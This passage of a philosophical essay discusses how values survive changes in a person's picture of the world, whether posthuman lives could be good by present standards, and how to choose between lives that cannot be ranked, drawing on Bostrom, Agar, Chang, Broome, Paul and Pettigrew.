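Wei Dai thinks people have mostly avoided this problem so far. They still see the world as made up of themselves, other people and lifeless matter, and turn to physics only for particular predictions. He doubts this will work once people have many copies or merge into group minds without clear boundaries. He also suggests that there may be no principled translation, because evolution put human models of the world together haphazardly. A commenter replied that there are likely to be too many translations,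 since many different goals would have the robot collecting the same coins in an ordinary house. Both could be right, because many translations may preserve people's everyday choices without any being principled enough to satisfy someone who dislikes arbitrary moral rules.

### Rescuing a value

Another proposal starts from what the old value referred to. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay from a website about mathematics and AI safety, gives the example of people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The essay recommends that they conclude that heat was moving particles all along and go on valuing it, rather than despair that there is "really" no heat. Its default rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X.

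The essay also separates facts from value judgements. Heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe, but this fact doesn't imply that heat has no value unless we also assume that only basic ingredients can be valuable. Similarly, an argument that posthuman life can't be good because it contains no separate persons needs the further premise that separateness was what made life good.

Rescue would help the doctor because she could ask why she wanted patients to be alive. If she cared about their ability to think and feel, the patient whose brain has stopped has lost what she valued, even though the patient still has a pulse.

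But what people treated as one value may have covered several things. Arbital imagines people who valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one kind of warmth. After learning that the two are different, they could value each separately or decide that only one had ever mattered. Happiness may be a more serious case. *Reward splintering for AI design* treats it as a bundle of features that usually occur together, such as smiling, feeling joy and knowing that life is good. A drug might produce the joy without the knowledge. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the researcher Stuart Armstrong places a change of ontology at one end of a continuum that also includes much smaller changes. He says that a concept sometimes has one clear extension and sometimes several. If several extensions remain after people have consulted their views about how to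 extend a value, *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends a conservative mixture of them. For happiness, this might mean preferring futures that contain the whole bundle.

Values based on a false theory are harder to translate. Scientists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Arbital suggests that someone who had decided to value caloric should go back to her feelings about warmth, which came before the theory, rather than look for the real thing most like caloric, perhaps electricity. Tegmark's machine could similarly examine why its makers cared about souls, and might find that they wanted people to be good and not to lose one another at death.

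Going back too far also risks losing good conclusions. The essay notes that belief in souls created equal by God helped to produce opposition to slavery. Anyone who discarded every conclusion people had reached through that belief might discard the case against slavery too. They would have to judge which conclusions to keep, and no rule about false theories could replace that judgment.

Consistency doesn't settle the matter either, because a person who stops caring about warmth is as consistent as one who values moving particles, and neither has a reason to switch. Arbital therefore appeals to the unsystematic feelings that people have before they adopt either view. It adds that humans are perhaps lucky to be unable to rewrite their minds, because someone who has talked herself out of a value still has the feeling and may change her mind. A posthuman who had deleted the feeling could not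 recover the value this way.

The usual examples, such as heat and coins, also make rescue look easier than it may be. *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers tend to choose crises whose solution seems fairly obvious.

### Concepts that survive a change of model

Recent work gives an exact condition under which a concept is certain to have a translation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different concepts. They call a concept a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

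- Mediation: to someone who knows the value of the concept, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the value of the concept.

For example, two well-separated portions of gas in the same container have the same temperature, so measuring either one reveals it. Someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing more about the particles in one portion by observing how those in the other move.

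Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's concept is a natural latent, the other agent's concepts determine it, provided those concepts fully explain the connection between the two parts. Roughly, any full explanation of the connection must include the information found in both parts. They also prove that this is guaranteed only for natural latents. An agent that valued a certain temperature could therefore switch from classical to quantum physics and still identify what it valued.

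The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Each batch nearly always reveals the majority in the other, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can then work out the majority with an uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits. The translation therefore loses little information, since a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit.

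The theorem is about concepts, not values, and Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents do not always exist. The concept of a particular person may roughly meet the redundancy condition today, because her face, her fingerprints and her memories each identify her. If someone copied her mind, the same memories would identify two people, and the concept would lose one of the features that made it easy to translate.

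Other concepts may divide as circumstances change. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) argues that consent could "fork" if AI assistants became good at winning people's trust. A user might explicitly approve something that she would have refused without the emotional bond. She would have consented in the sense of giving approval, but not in the sense of choosing without manipulation. Spizzirri thinks that a system trained before the fork could not tell the two senses apart, because the distinction did not exist yet. This overstates how new the distinction is, since courts were setting aside gifts made under undue influence long before AI existed. The older concept of consent therefore already gives a reason to prefer the second sense.

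Researchers have not yet settled how an agent should handle such changes in general. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists among its open questions how agents should update their beliefs when the definition of the world's states may change.

### Values that are undefined for some states

If the doctor found no acceptable translation for the patient on the ventilator, she would lack an answer only for that case. Her utility function would still cover the other two states, so she could go on preferring health to death, and her earlier judgements about living and dead patients would be as correct as before.

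She might even get part of an answer there by accepting only the comparisons that hold on every good map. The two best maps give the patient's condition utilities of 0.79 and 0.21, so both rank it below health and above death, but they lead to different decisions about the operation. She could therefore rank the three conditions but could not decide whether to operate.

How much of their values people can translate also depends on how much of the old ontology remains. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives losing faith in God as a human example of such a crisis. Wei Dai doubts that this crisis is severe, because the former believer's picture of the world still includes herself, other people and ordinary matter. A posthuman transition would likewise disturb some concepts much more than others, so anyone who claims that present values will not apply to posthuman life needs to specify which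 values and which posthuman states they mean.

An undefined value is different from a value of zero. Suppose someone argues that merged minds do not fit any human idea of a good life, and concludes that a future full of them would be worthless. She has assigned those minds a utility of 0, and she must justify that number as much as someone who assigns a higher one.

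## Whether posthuman life could be good by present standards

Many transhumanists think people can judge a posthuman life by their present values. They expect such a life to be better than a human life because it would contain more of what people already value, such as health, knowledge and love. If they are right about even one possible posthuman life, at least some present values still apply after the transition, and that life ranks above some human lives.

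### Kurzweil's account

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines instead of competing with them. Tiny robots in the brain would first assist a person's neurons and later do most of her thinking. He thinks she would survive the change because a person is a pattern, like the shape water makes as it flows past a rock, and a pattern can last while its material changes. He writes that the new intelligence "will continue to represent the human civilization" because it would grow out of people.

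Kurzweil grants that it is hard to see past the singularity, but he rejects the claim that nothing can be known about life after it. Physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without entering one, and he thinks abstract reasoning can also tell people something about life after the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he compares the change with the growth of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, in our ancestors. That growth made language, art and science possible, and he expects a comparable gain when people connect their brains to computers. The comparison only partly supports his optimism. People today are glad that their ancestors' brains grew, but they are judging with the larger brains, and an ape that cared only about food and company might have seen little point in the change.

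Kurzweil also claims that evolution, in which he includes technology, moves towards greater complexity, elegance, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. Believers describe God as having these qualities without limit, so he concludes that evolution moves towards God, though it never arrives, and that leaving biology behind is a spiritual undertaking. Most people already value knowledge, beauty, creativity and love, so if he is right, posthuman life should be good by present standards.

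The history of life gives weak support for such a direction. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants. This has sometimes produced larger brains, but it has also produced tapeworms, which lost the gut their ancestors had. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, points out that simple cells survived the evolution of complex ones and found more places to live. Evolution has added complex organisms without making all life more complex, and nothing in this record shows a trend towards love.

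Familiar words may also hide how much would change. Love is normally one person's care for another, so if two lovers merged into a single mind, it would be unclear whether they had achieved the greatest possible love or ended it. Kurzweil's list also provides no way to judge cases where its items conflict, such as a posthuman with a thousand times a human's knowledge but half the capacity for love.

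Max More's *Principles of Extropy*, the extropians' statement of their values, includes a principle of self-transformation, which More explains as continual ethical, intellectual and physical self-improvement. Someone who accepts this principle can already aim to become a very different person. But improvement has to be judged by some standard. If she uses her present one, the principle permits only changes she would approve of today. If she lets each later self set the standard, a treatment that made her content with anything would count as an improvement.

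Allen Porter suggests that transhumanists have an obvious motive for stressing their continuity with older traditions, because doing so reassures people who worry about a break between the human and the posthuman. This motive doesn't make the claim of continuity false, but the claim still needs an argument.

### What people would want if they knew more

Nick Bostrom offers an argument in "Transhumanist Values" (2005). It relies on a theory of the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a person's values are what she would want to want under ideal conditions. The double "want" is there because people have desires they would rather lose, such as a smoker's desire for cigarettes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

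1. Something is a value for you if and only if you would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible.
2. Perfect acquaintance with some ways of living may require capacities that no human has.
3. If you were perfectly acquainted with some of these ways of living, you might want to want them.
4. So some posthuman ways of living may already be values for you, even though you cannot yet appreciate them.

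Bostrom thinks that some of a person's present ideals may lie outside the range of lives that her biology allows. Her present values may favor a way of life she has never heard of, so he is not asking her to give them up for posthuman ones.

The argument depends on what "perfectly acquainted" means. If it means as well acquainted as a human can be, no value could depend on capacities beyond the human range, and the conclusion does not follow. Bostrom therefore needs an ideal that no human can meet. In the third step, he also claims only that people might want these lives. Perfect acquaintance might equally make people reject them, so the argument shows that posthuman values could be ours without showing that any are.

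Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, suggests that humans may not know what they are missing in posthuman emotions, just as a ten-year-old who finds kissing disgusting cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love.

### Whether acquaintance would change the person

The boy's case shows a difficulty with the first step. He will probably come to value love after puberty, but puberty will give him new desires as well as acquaint him with love. If he could know exactly what being in love is like while keeping the desires of a ten-year-old, he might still not want it. In that case love is not yet a value for him on Lewis's theory, although it will become one.

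Similarly, suppose a surgeon could give a woman either of two implants, each of which would let her hear every structure in a piece of posthuman music. The implants connect hearing to pleasure in different ways, so she would find the music wonderful with the first and dull with the second. Whether she would want to want this music if she were acquainted with it then depends on which implant the surgeon chooses, so her present dispositions don't settle the question.

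Bostrom's argument would be much stronger if every reasonable way of giving her the new hearing led to the same verdict, because the verdict would then plausibly come from something in her that the operation had not changed, such as a love of complicated patterns. Such agreement is likely for small extensions of what people already enjoy. It is less likely for an emotion that no human has felt, because whoever built the capacity for it would also have to decide how it affected her other desires.

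The philosopher David Sobel raised a related problem for all theories of this kind in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). You would have to lack knowledge of other lives to know what it is like to live as an Amish person who has never seriously considered them, but you would need that knowledge to compare the lives. A posthuman looking back on her human life faces the same problem. She may remember that an evening with her family once seemed enough, but if it no longer seems so to her, she is a poor judge of how good it was.

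Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who opposes radical enhancement, uses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* to make a similar point in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). Aliens replace the people of a small town with calm, unemotional copies, who recommend the change to anyone still human. Even if a townsman believed he would be glad afterwards, he would have no reason to want the change now, because he now values the love that the copies lack. Most viewers will agree with Agar, but partly because the copies seem to be different people, and the case is less clear if the same person survives.

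Bostrom lists conditions under which a posthuman would most plausibly be the person she was before. She should gain capacities without losing old ones, over a long time, and choose each step freely. She should still be able to use her old capacities at times, and keep her memories, many of her basic desires and dispositions, and many of her relationships. The change should also fit the story she tells about her life. He thinks she could remain the same person even if some of these conditions failed, and he warns against holding technology to a stricter standard than we apply to migration or religious conversion.

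These conditions also make it more likely that she will judge her new life partly by her old values. But a woman who keeps most of her desires cannot become fully acquainted with a life that depends on having lost them. So no one could both meet Bostrom's conditions and have the acquaintance with such a life that Lewis's theory requires.

### The case by degrees

In his 2008 essay, Bostrom counts someone as posthuman if she greatly exceeds what any present human could achieve without new technology in at least one of three respects: how long she stays healthy, how well she thinks, or how well she feels and responds to life. He argues, without relying on Lewis's theory, that people already value gains in each, that those best placed to judge usually want more, and that there is no reason to think gains stop being worthwhile exactly where the human range ends.

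Bostrom's evidence is best for health. In one study he cites, researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 whether they would accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health. About 41% would not give up any time, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. Much younger people often say they would not want to live that long. In another survey, only 27% said they wanted to reach 100, but 64% said reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking. Bostrom concludes that people's first answers to such questions are unreliable. That seems right, but it is also a reason to be careful with the 64% figure.

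In the case of thinking, he relies on his impression that gifted people are at least as eager to improve their gifts as anyone else. He supposes that even musicians in permanent solitary confinement, with no audience to impress, would keep practising. He admits that talented people might have wanted the talent more to begin with, in which case their eagerness is weak evidence of what talent is worth.

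Bostrom also imagines the process of becoming posthuman. At first your knee stops hurting, you remember names and you start to play the saxophone. By your 170th birthday, you talk with your friends in a language that has grown out of English and can express thoughts no unaltered human could have. The music you enjoy is to Mozart as Mozart is to bad Muzak. Readers can easily endorse the early changes, but they have to take Bostrom's word that the later language and music are good, since they cannot understand either.

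Given his definition, the conclusion is easier to accept than it may look. A woman who was still healthy at 300 but had an ordinary mind would be posthuman, and hardly anyone would say her life was impossible to judge. Her case refutes the claim that no posthuman life can be good by present standards. Vinge, however, was writing about minds that differ in kind from human ones, and we can learn little about such minds from evidence about people in their nineties.

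Bostrom's own comparison shows another limit of patients' testimony. Most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living, though many able-bodied people expect they would rather die. The paraplegics' testimony is good evidence that life with paraplegia is worth living, but not that it is better than life without it. Likewise, a contented posthuman could show that her life was worth living without showing that she had been right to change.

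### Whether small steps add up

Each step in Bostrom's story seems to improve on the one before. If we judge every step by the same standard, it follows that the last stage is much better than the first, but this may not follow if each step changes the standard.

Suppose that a woman's first enhancement is worth 9 points by her present standards, and that each later one is worth a point less than the one before. The tenth is then worth nothing and the eleventh makes her life worse. By these standards, the total value of n enhancements is

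9 + 8 + 7 + … + (10 − n) = n(19 − n)/2.

The total reaches 45 after nine enhancements, returns to 0 after nineteen and falls to −165 after thirty. If each enhancement changes her standards a little, so that the next one always seems worth 9 points, she will freely choose all thirty without making any mistake by the standards she has at the time. Before she started, she would still have regarded the result as a disaster.

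Bostrom's best answer compares becoming posthuman to growing up. A six-year-old who saw a full day of his adult life might be appalled by the meetings and the lack of toys, but growing up isn't bad for him. Bostrom adds that if people normally matured into posthumans, everyone would regard failure to do so as a misfortune, just as they now do when a child never develops adult abilities.

The answer shows that the starting standard is not always right, but not that the later one is. People trust adults over children partly because every adult has been a child, and because adults can explain many of a child's mistakes in terms that the child will later accept. They do not trust every later standard this way, since a man who joins a cult may also pass through thirty small steps and end up pitying his former self. To tell maturing from being corrupted, we need some reason to believe that the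 later self has learned something and has not just come to want something else. A posthuman could supply such a reason by explaining to humans what they had got wrong, but if she could not explain it, they would have only her word that she had learned anything.

### Agar's species-relativism

Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, recalls that Agar had once defended parents who wanted to enhance their children. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argued that people should reject radical enhancement, meaning improvement far beyond what humans can now achieve. His main reason is what he calls species-relativism, the view that experiences and ways of living that members of one species are right to value may have no value for members of another. A human could therefore be right not to want a life that a posthuman would be right to enjoy.

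Parents' love shows why this is plausible. A father does not think his daughter is the best child in the world, but he would not swap her for a cleverer one. He is attached to her because she is his daughter, not because of how she ranks among children. Agar thinks people are attached to human experiences in a somewhat similar way, and that radical enhancement would cut them off from experiences that give their lives meaning.

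Bostrom discusses a similar objection. It would not be good for a clover to become a rhododendron, because a thriving clover thrives as much as any other plant. Perhaps a good life for a human likewise makes sense only within a human way of life. He replies that plants have no interests of their own, whereas people can take an interest in becoming something else. He also points out that many interests depend on what a person happens to be. Humans have a reason to sleep because they need to, but this is no reason to refuse a change that would remove the need.

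A father who learned that an operation would end his love for his daughter, and with it any wish to see her, would normally count that as a reason to refuse. Bostrom accepts that some interests work this way, and gives the example of Mr. Bloggs, who is so devoted to his wife that becoming posthuman against her wishes would be bad for him overall. But Bostrom considers Mr. Bloggs a special case, and thinks most people could keep their commitments and might even keep them better. So part of the disagreement is about how many people are like Mr. Bloggs, and how much of what people love they could go on loving as posthumans.

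Species is probably the wrong place to draw Agar's line. If a man's mind grew a thousandfold while his body stayed the same, he could still have children with an unaltered woman, and a biologist would have little reason to put him in a new species. Yet his life would be as foreign to his neighbours as any that Agar worries about. The man's capacities and way of life must be what matters. These also vary among humans, and people sometimes give up much of what they valued to make a large change, such as entering a monastery.

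In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar puts more weight on the degree of enhancement and contrasts two ideals. On the objective ideal, the more an enhancement improves a capacity, the more it is worth. On the anthropocentric ideal, which he defends, some larger improvements are worth less to humans than smaller ones. A person who trains for a marathon can share in the effort of the best runners. If she could run the distance in a few minutes, the achievements she used to admire would no longer mean much to her, and a human audience could hardly imagine what she was doing. Agar adds that, for many practical purposes, people can use machines outside their bodies without becoming like machines themselves.

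This applies to the woman with thirty enhancements, whose life is best after the ninth by the standards she started with. Agar would advise her to stop there, while Bostrom would ask why those standards should decide the matter. Neither answer requires present values to stop applying. If anything, Agar applies them more strictly than Bostrom, since Agar uses them to reject lives that posthumans might love.

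### One good life and a good future

Even if some posthuman lives would be good, it may be unwise to aim for them. Holm (2016), in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, concludes that it is close to impossible to assess whether a posthuman future is ethically desirable. Bostrom's claims are compatible with this, because he argues only that some possible posthuman lives would be very good and that it could be good for most people to have one. He sets aside risk, cost and social conflict, and assumes a posthuman society that suits its members about as well as present society suits people. He says this assumption is not a forecast, but someone deciding whether to aim for a posthuman life would also need a forecast.

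Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, argues that anyone who says posthuman life will be better must be able to imagine it as an extension of present values. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can decide to try it because she likes flying and taking risks. But a posthuman world would result from countless choices by people with different values, so nobody can say what they would be agreeing to, and "an unknown by definition cannot be a reason". He adds that better capacities do not guarantee a better life. In an example he borrows, Cynthia's great gift for empathy could have made her a kind social worker, but she uses it to sell non-existent properties to pensioners.

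Vaccari is right about Cynthia, but people can have a reason to pursue something unknown. Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and a sea, and suggests that so much land probably contains something valuable. Similarly, there are many more possible posthuman lives than human ones, so it would be surprising if all the best lives were human.

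If the values of possible lives follow a bell curve and we draw lives from it at random, the best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the worst about 1.5 below it. With 1,000 lives, both distances grow to about 3.2, but the average stays the same. A larger range of lives therefore makes it likely that some are wonderful and others terrible. It gives people a reason to explore if they can choose among the lives they find, or at least turn back. The tribe can send scouts who come home, but a person who has become posthuman may be unable to return, or may no longer want to.

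Ćirković defends transhumanism against Adam Kirsch, who fears that its goal is a world without humans. In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), Kirsch groups transhumanists with environmentalists who would welcome human extinction. Ćirković replies that ordinary humans could live on alongside posthumans, as simple cells live alongside complex ones, and that even a world with no humans left need not be "the world without our values". Both outcomes are possible but not certain, and he says that which one follows depends on people's decisions.

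He also approves of Robin Hanson's argument that natural selection favours those who side with their descendants, however strange they are. But this gives humans no reason of their own to want such descendants. Bostrom notes that a man could now best spread his genes by donating as much sperm as possible to fertility clinics, yet Bostrom knows of no moral philosopher who regards this as the best human life.

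### When nothing needs doing

In 2008 Bostrom responded to the worry that posthumans would find their old challenges too easy by saying that they could take on harder ones. His book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world where that answer fails. Technology there has advanced about as far as it can, and people can reshape their own minds. Machines do every job better than people, so nobody needs to work. Nobody needs to exercise either, because a drug gives the same benefits, or to study, because a machine could put the knowledge directly into a brain. Even parents might wonder whether a robot would look after their baby better.

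Bostrom thinks much of posthuman life would still be good by ordinary standards. People could feel intense pleasure and have rich experiences of beautiful or important things. They could do things for their own sake, and set themselves goals that they could achieve only by their own effort. A golfer who had a machine drop the ball into the hole, for example, would not be playing golf. Some purposes would come from other people. If a man's late mother had asked him to cook her recipes himself, having a robot cook them would not fulfil her wish.

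These goods may not make up for no longer being needed. A doctor who has spent her life treating malaria might find games a poor substitute for that work once the disease is gone. She might reasonably think that her life had lost something, but she would still be wrong to wish the disease back, because her patients' lives are much better without it.

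## Choosing between lives that cannot be ranked

The end of malaria was plainly worth the doctor's loss of purpose. The comparison is harder when a person would give up one good thing in her own life to gain another. Suppose a surgeon offers Nora, a 45-year-old teacher, an irreversible operation that would enlarge her mind far beyond the human range. She would understand much more of the world, but she would lose most of her closeness to her husband and friends, who could no longer understand what she cared about.

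Suppose that only closeness and understanding affect how good her life is, and that each gets a score out of 10. Her human life scores 8 for closeness and 2 for understanding, written (8, 2), and her posthuman life scores (2, 8).

### The small-improvement argument

Nora can combine the two scores if she decides how much each good counts. Let w be the weight of closeness and 1 − w the weight of understanding. A life that scores (a, b) is then worth wa + (1 − w)b. Suppose that reasonable people may give closeness any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, and that any weight outside this range is a mistake.

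| Weight of closeness | Human life (8, 2) | Posthuman life (2, 8) | Improved human life (8.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 3.95 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5.25 |
| 0.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 6.55 |

The posthuman life is better at a weight of 0.3 and the human life is better at 0.7, so neither is better under every admissible weight. The two lives are not equally good either. Suppose Nora's husband retires early and they spend more time together, which raises her human life to (8.5, 2). This is better than the original human life under every weight. If the original were exactly as good as the posthuman life, the improved life would have to be better than the posthuman life too, just as anyone taller than one of two equally tall people is taller than both. But at a weight of 0.3 the posthuman life still scores higher, 6.2 to 3.95.

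Joseph Raz applied the same reasoning to his example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument.

The general rule is that one life is better than another only if it scores higher under every admissible weighting, and two lives are equally good only if they tie under every one. A larger improvement can therefore make one life better than the other. If Nora could raise the understanding in her human life from 2 to 5.5, that life would score higher even at a weight of 0.3, by 6.25 to 6.2. The rule assumes that goods simply add up, which may be wrong. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, points out that extra pleasure might make a life worse by unbalancing it.

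Raz also gave a reason to expect such cases. If someone offered you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, you would probably feel insulted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thought this was because people are capable of companionship only if they refuse to rank it against money at all, even as the more valuable of the two. Similarly, if the operation led Nora to treat her marriage as worth a certain amount of understanding, she might have lost the marriage even if she still came home every evening. Chang objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. If so, incommensurability might not hold for posthumans who had nothing like marriage.

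### Poor lives and excellent ones

Nora's case does not show that every human life is impossible to rank against every posthuman one. Chang argues that people can almost always compare a very poor example of one kind of thing with an excellent example of another. It may be impossible to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Mozart was certainly more creative than Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor whom Chang invents.

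The same is true of lives. Suppose the surgeon bungles the operation and leaves Nora with a posthuman life of (1, 3). That life has more understanding than her human life, but her human life is better under every admissible weight, by 3.8 to 2.4 at one end of the range and 6.2 to 1.6 at the other. The successful posthuman life of (2, 8) is also better under every admissible weight than a lonely and ignorant human life of (3, 1), although the human life has more closeness.

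If the scores are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, about 24% of pairs of lives cannot be ranked. If every weight from 0 to 1 were admissible, the figure would rise to 50%, because one life could then rank above another only by containing more of both goods. Real lives are not random draws, so these percentages are only illustrations. But someone who claims that no human life ranks above or below any posthuman one has to defend much more than Nora's case, including the claim that a posthuman life of unbroken agony is no worse than a happy human life.

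### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Philosophers disagree about how to explain cases where neither of two options seems better. Some think that one is better or that they are equal, and that we don't know which. On this view there is a correct weight for closeness, and Nora has not found it. Chang replies with a choice between coffee and tea. You may judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would still not taste better than the coffee. There seems to be no hidden fact to discover, because you are the authority on what tastes better to you.

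It is less clear that Nora has the same authority over which life would be better for her. For such cases, Chang replies that people who have studied two options thoroughly may have positive evidence that neither is better, rather than merely lacking evidence that one is. She imagines a committee of philosophers who read everything two job candidates have written and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Their reading gives them some reason to believe this, but they could still be wrong.

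John Broome thinks the difficulty comes from vagueness. Some men are borderline bald, and counting their hairs more carefully will not settle whether they are bald. Broome thinks "better than" has borderline cases too. If Nora's choice is one of them, it is neither true nor false that the posthuman life is better.

Broome's argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle. If it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Suppose we gradually reduce the understanding in Nora's posthuman life. By the rule above, her human life becomes better once understanding falls below about 4.57. That boundary looks far too sharp, so suppose instead that for some posthuman lives near it, it is unclear whether the human life is better. It is clearly false that those posthuman lives are better, because they are much worse when closeness has a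 weight of 0.7. The collapsing principle then implies that the human life is better than each of them, which contradicts the supposition that this was unclear. Broome finds a perfectly sharp boundary hard to believe, and concludes that there is only vagueness and no true incommensurability.

Many philosophers reject the principle. Erik Carlson calls it dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), and Elson argues in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* that it leads to a contradiction whenever anything is a borderline case. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) describes a formal model that allows both incommensurable values and vague comparisons. In Nora's case, there might be no exact figure for the lowest weight a reasonable person could give to closeness. Some pairs of lives would then be definitely unrankable and others would be borderline.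 Vagueness could still be the right account without Broome's principle. Elson defends that account in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, arguing that it explains most of what is puzzling about such choices.

Chang herself thinks the options are comparable. She believes there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Her argument starts with a posthuman life of (2, 4.5), which is comparable with Nora's human life because it is worse. Chang thinks a tiny gain in one good cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. So (2, 4.6) is comparable with the human life too, and repeating the step shows the same for every life up to (2, 8). Since (2, 8) is neither better than the human life, nor worse, nor equally good, the two must stand in some other relation.

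Chang accepts that her argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. But she notes that some arguments of this form are sound. For example, adding one to a whole number always gives another whole number, however often we repeat it. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, doubts that any argument of this kind can establish parity.

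Chang also distinguishes hard comparisons from borderline cases by how people may settle them. If someone had to sort a borderline man as bald or not bald, and nothing depended on the answer, he could toss a coin. She thinks a coin toss could not properly settle whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, because there would still be something to argue about. The difference is real, but it may show only that people care more about creativity than about baldness. It is hard to imagine comparing two lives when nothing depends on the answer.

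### Paul's argument about new experiences

So far, we have assumed that Nora knows how much closeness and understanding each life would contain. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that someone in her position could not know nearly enough to make the usual kind of calculation.

In that calculation, Nora would multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the higher total. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, considers people who decide whether to have a child by thinking about what it would be like for them. She compares them with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. Mary still does not know what it is like to see red, so she can't tell whether she will find it delightful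 or frightening. Paul thinks having a first child is also unlike anything a person has experienced before, so a childless person has no acceptable way to assign a value to it and cannot do the calculation.

A choice like this is transformative in two ways. It teaches the person something she could not have learned otherwise, and it may also change what she cares about most. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is transformative only in the first way. Surgery already offers some people a new sense, such as hearing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses as a practical case. Nora's operation would be a more extreme case.

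Rules for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown do not solve Nora's problem. For example, to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, she would have to know how bad each option's worst outcome was, and she doesn't. Dividing the outcomes into "posthuman life is wonderful" and "posthuman life is horrible" does not help either, because she doesn't know how wonderful or how horrible it could be.

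Paul's argument applies equally to refusing the operation. If Nora refused because she expected to dislike posthuman life, she would be relying on a value she had no basis for assigning. But the argument covers only choices based on what an experience would be like. If Nora refused because she had promised her husband to stay with him, or accepted because she wanted to cure a disease, she would not need to know how posthuman life would feel.

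The argument also doesn't show that the two lives are impossible to rank, because one option can be much better than another even if the person choosing can't know which. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite can't know whether she would prefer it to marmalade, but she might turn out to hate it.

One reply is that new experiences are rarely completely new. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that their resemblance to past experiences often gives people enough partial knowledge to estimate how desirable they would be. This is plausible for parenthood, since most people have loved someone and gone without sleep, but less so for Nora's choice. She knows what it is like to understand a difficult idea after a long struggle, but she may be able to infer little from that about understanding a thousand such ideas at once.

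### Pettigrew's reply

Richard Pettigrew came to the subject after struggling for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, replies to Paul by treating a person's ignorance of her own future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. Nora can divide the outcome "I have the operation" according to how much she would value the life it led to. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she would value it at 9, a 30% chance that she would value it at 5 and a 20% chance that she would value it at 1. Its expected value is

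0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.2.

She can make this calculation without knowing what posthuman life is like, because it requires only evidence about how people like her tend to respond to such changes.

That evidence may be poor. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that war makes some people kinder and others more callous, so even a familiar kind of transformation can have opposite effects on different people. Paul also denies that people in this position can reasonably limit the range of possible values. If the worst outcome were worth −20 instead of 1, the expected value would fall from 6.2 to 2, and the first person to have the operation would have hardly any basis for choosing between those two values for the worst outcome. Pettigrew's method is useful only when someone has evidence about the extremes, which Nora might lack.

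Paul also objects that if Nora decided by consulting statistics about other people, she would be setting aside her own view of her future, and the choice would not be authentically hers. Pettigrew discusses this objection too. Paul suggests that people should instead decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be. This would give Nora a reason to accept if she valued such discoveries enough. But curiosity about a life is a weak reason to enter it forever, especially if it might be terrible.

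Even if Nora could predict her future values, she would still have to decide which of her values should count. Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves who disagree, and argues that Nora should combine her present beliefs about what is likely to happen with a weighted average of all these selves' values.

Suppose Nora now gives closeness a weight of 0.7, but at twenty, when she wanted to learn everything, she gave it only 0.3. If she stays human, her values won't change. If she has the operation, she expects to value her new life at 6.2, as calculated above.

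| Self | Value of the human life | Value of the posthuman life |
|---|---|---|
| Nora at twenty | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Nora now | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Nora later, living that life | 6.2 | 6.2 |

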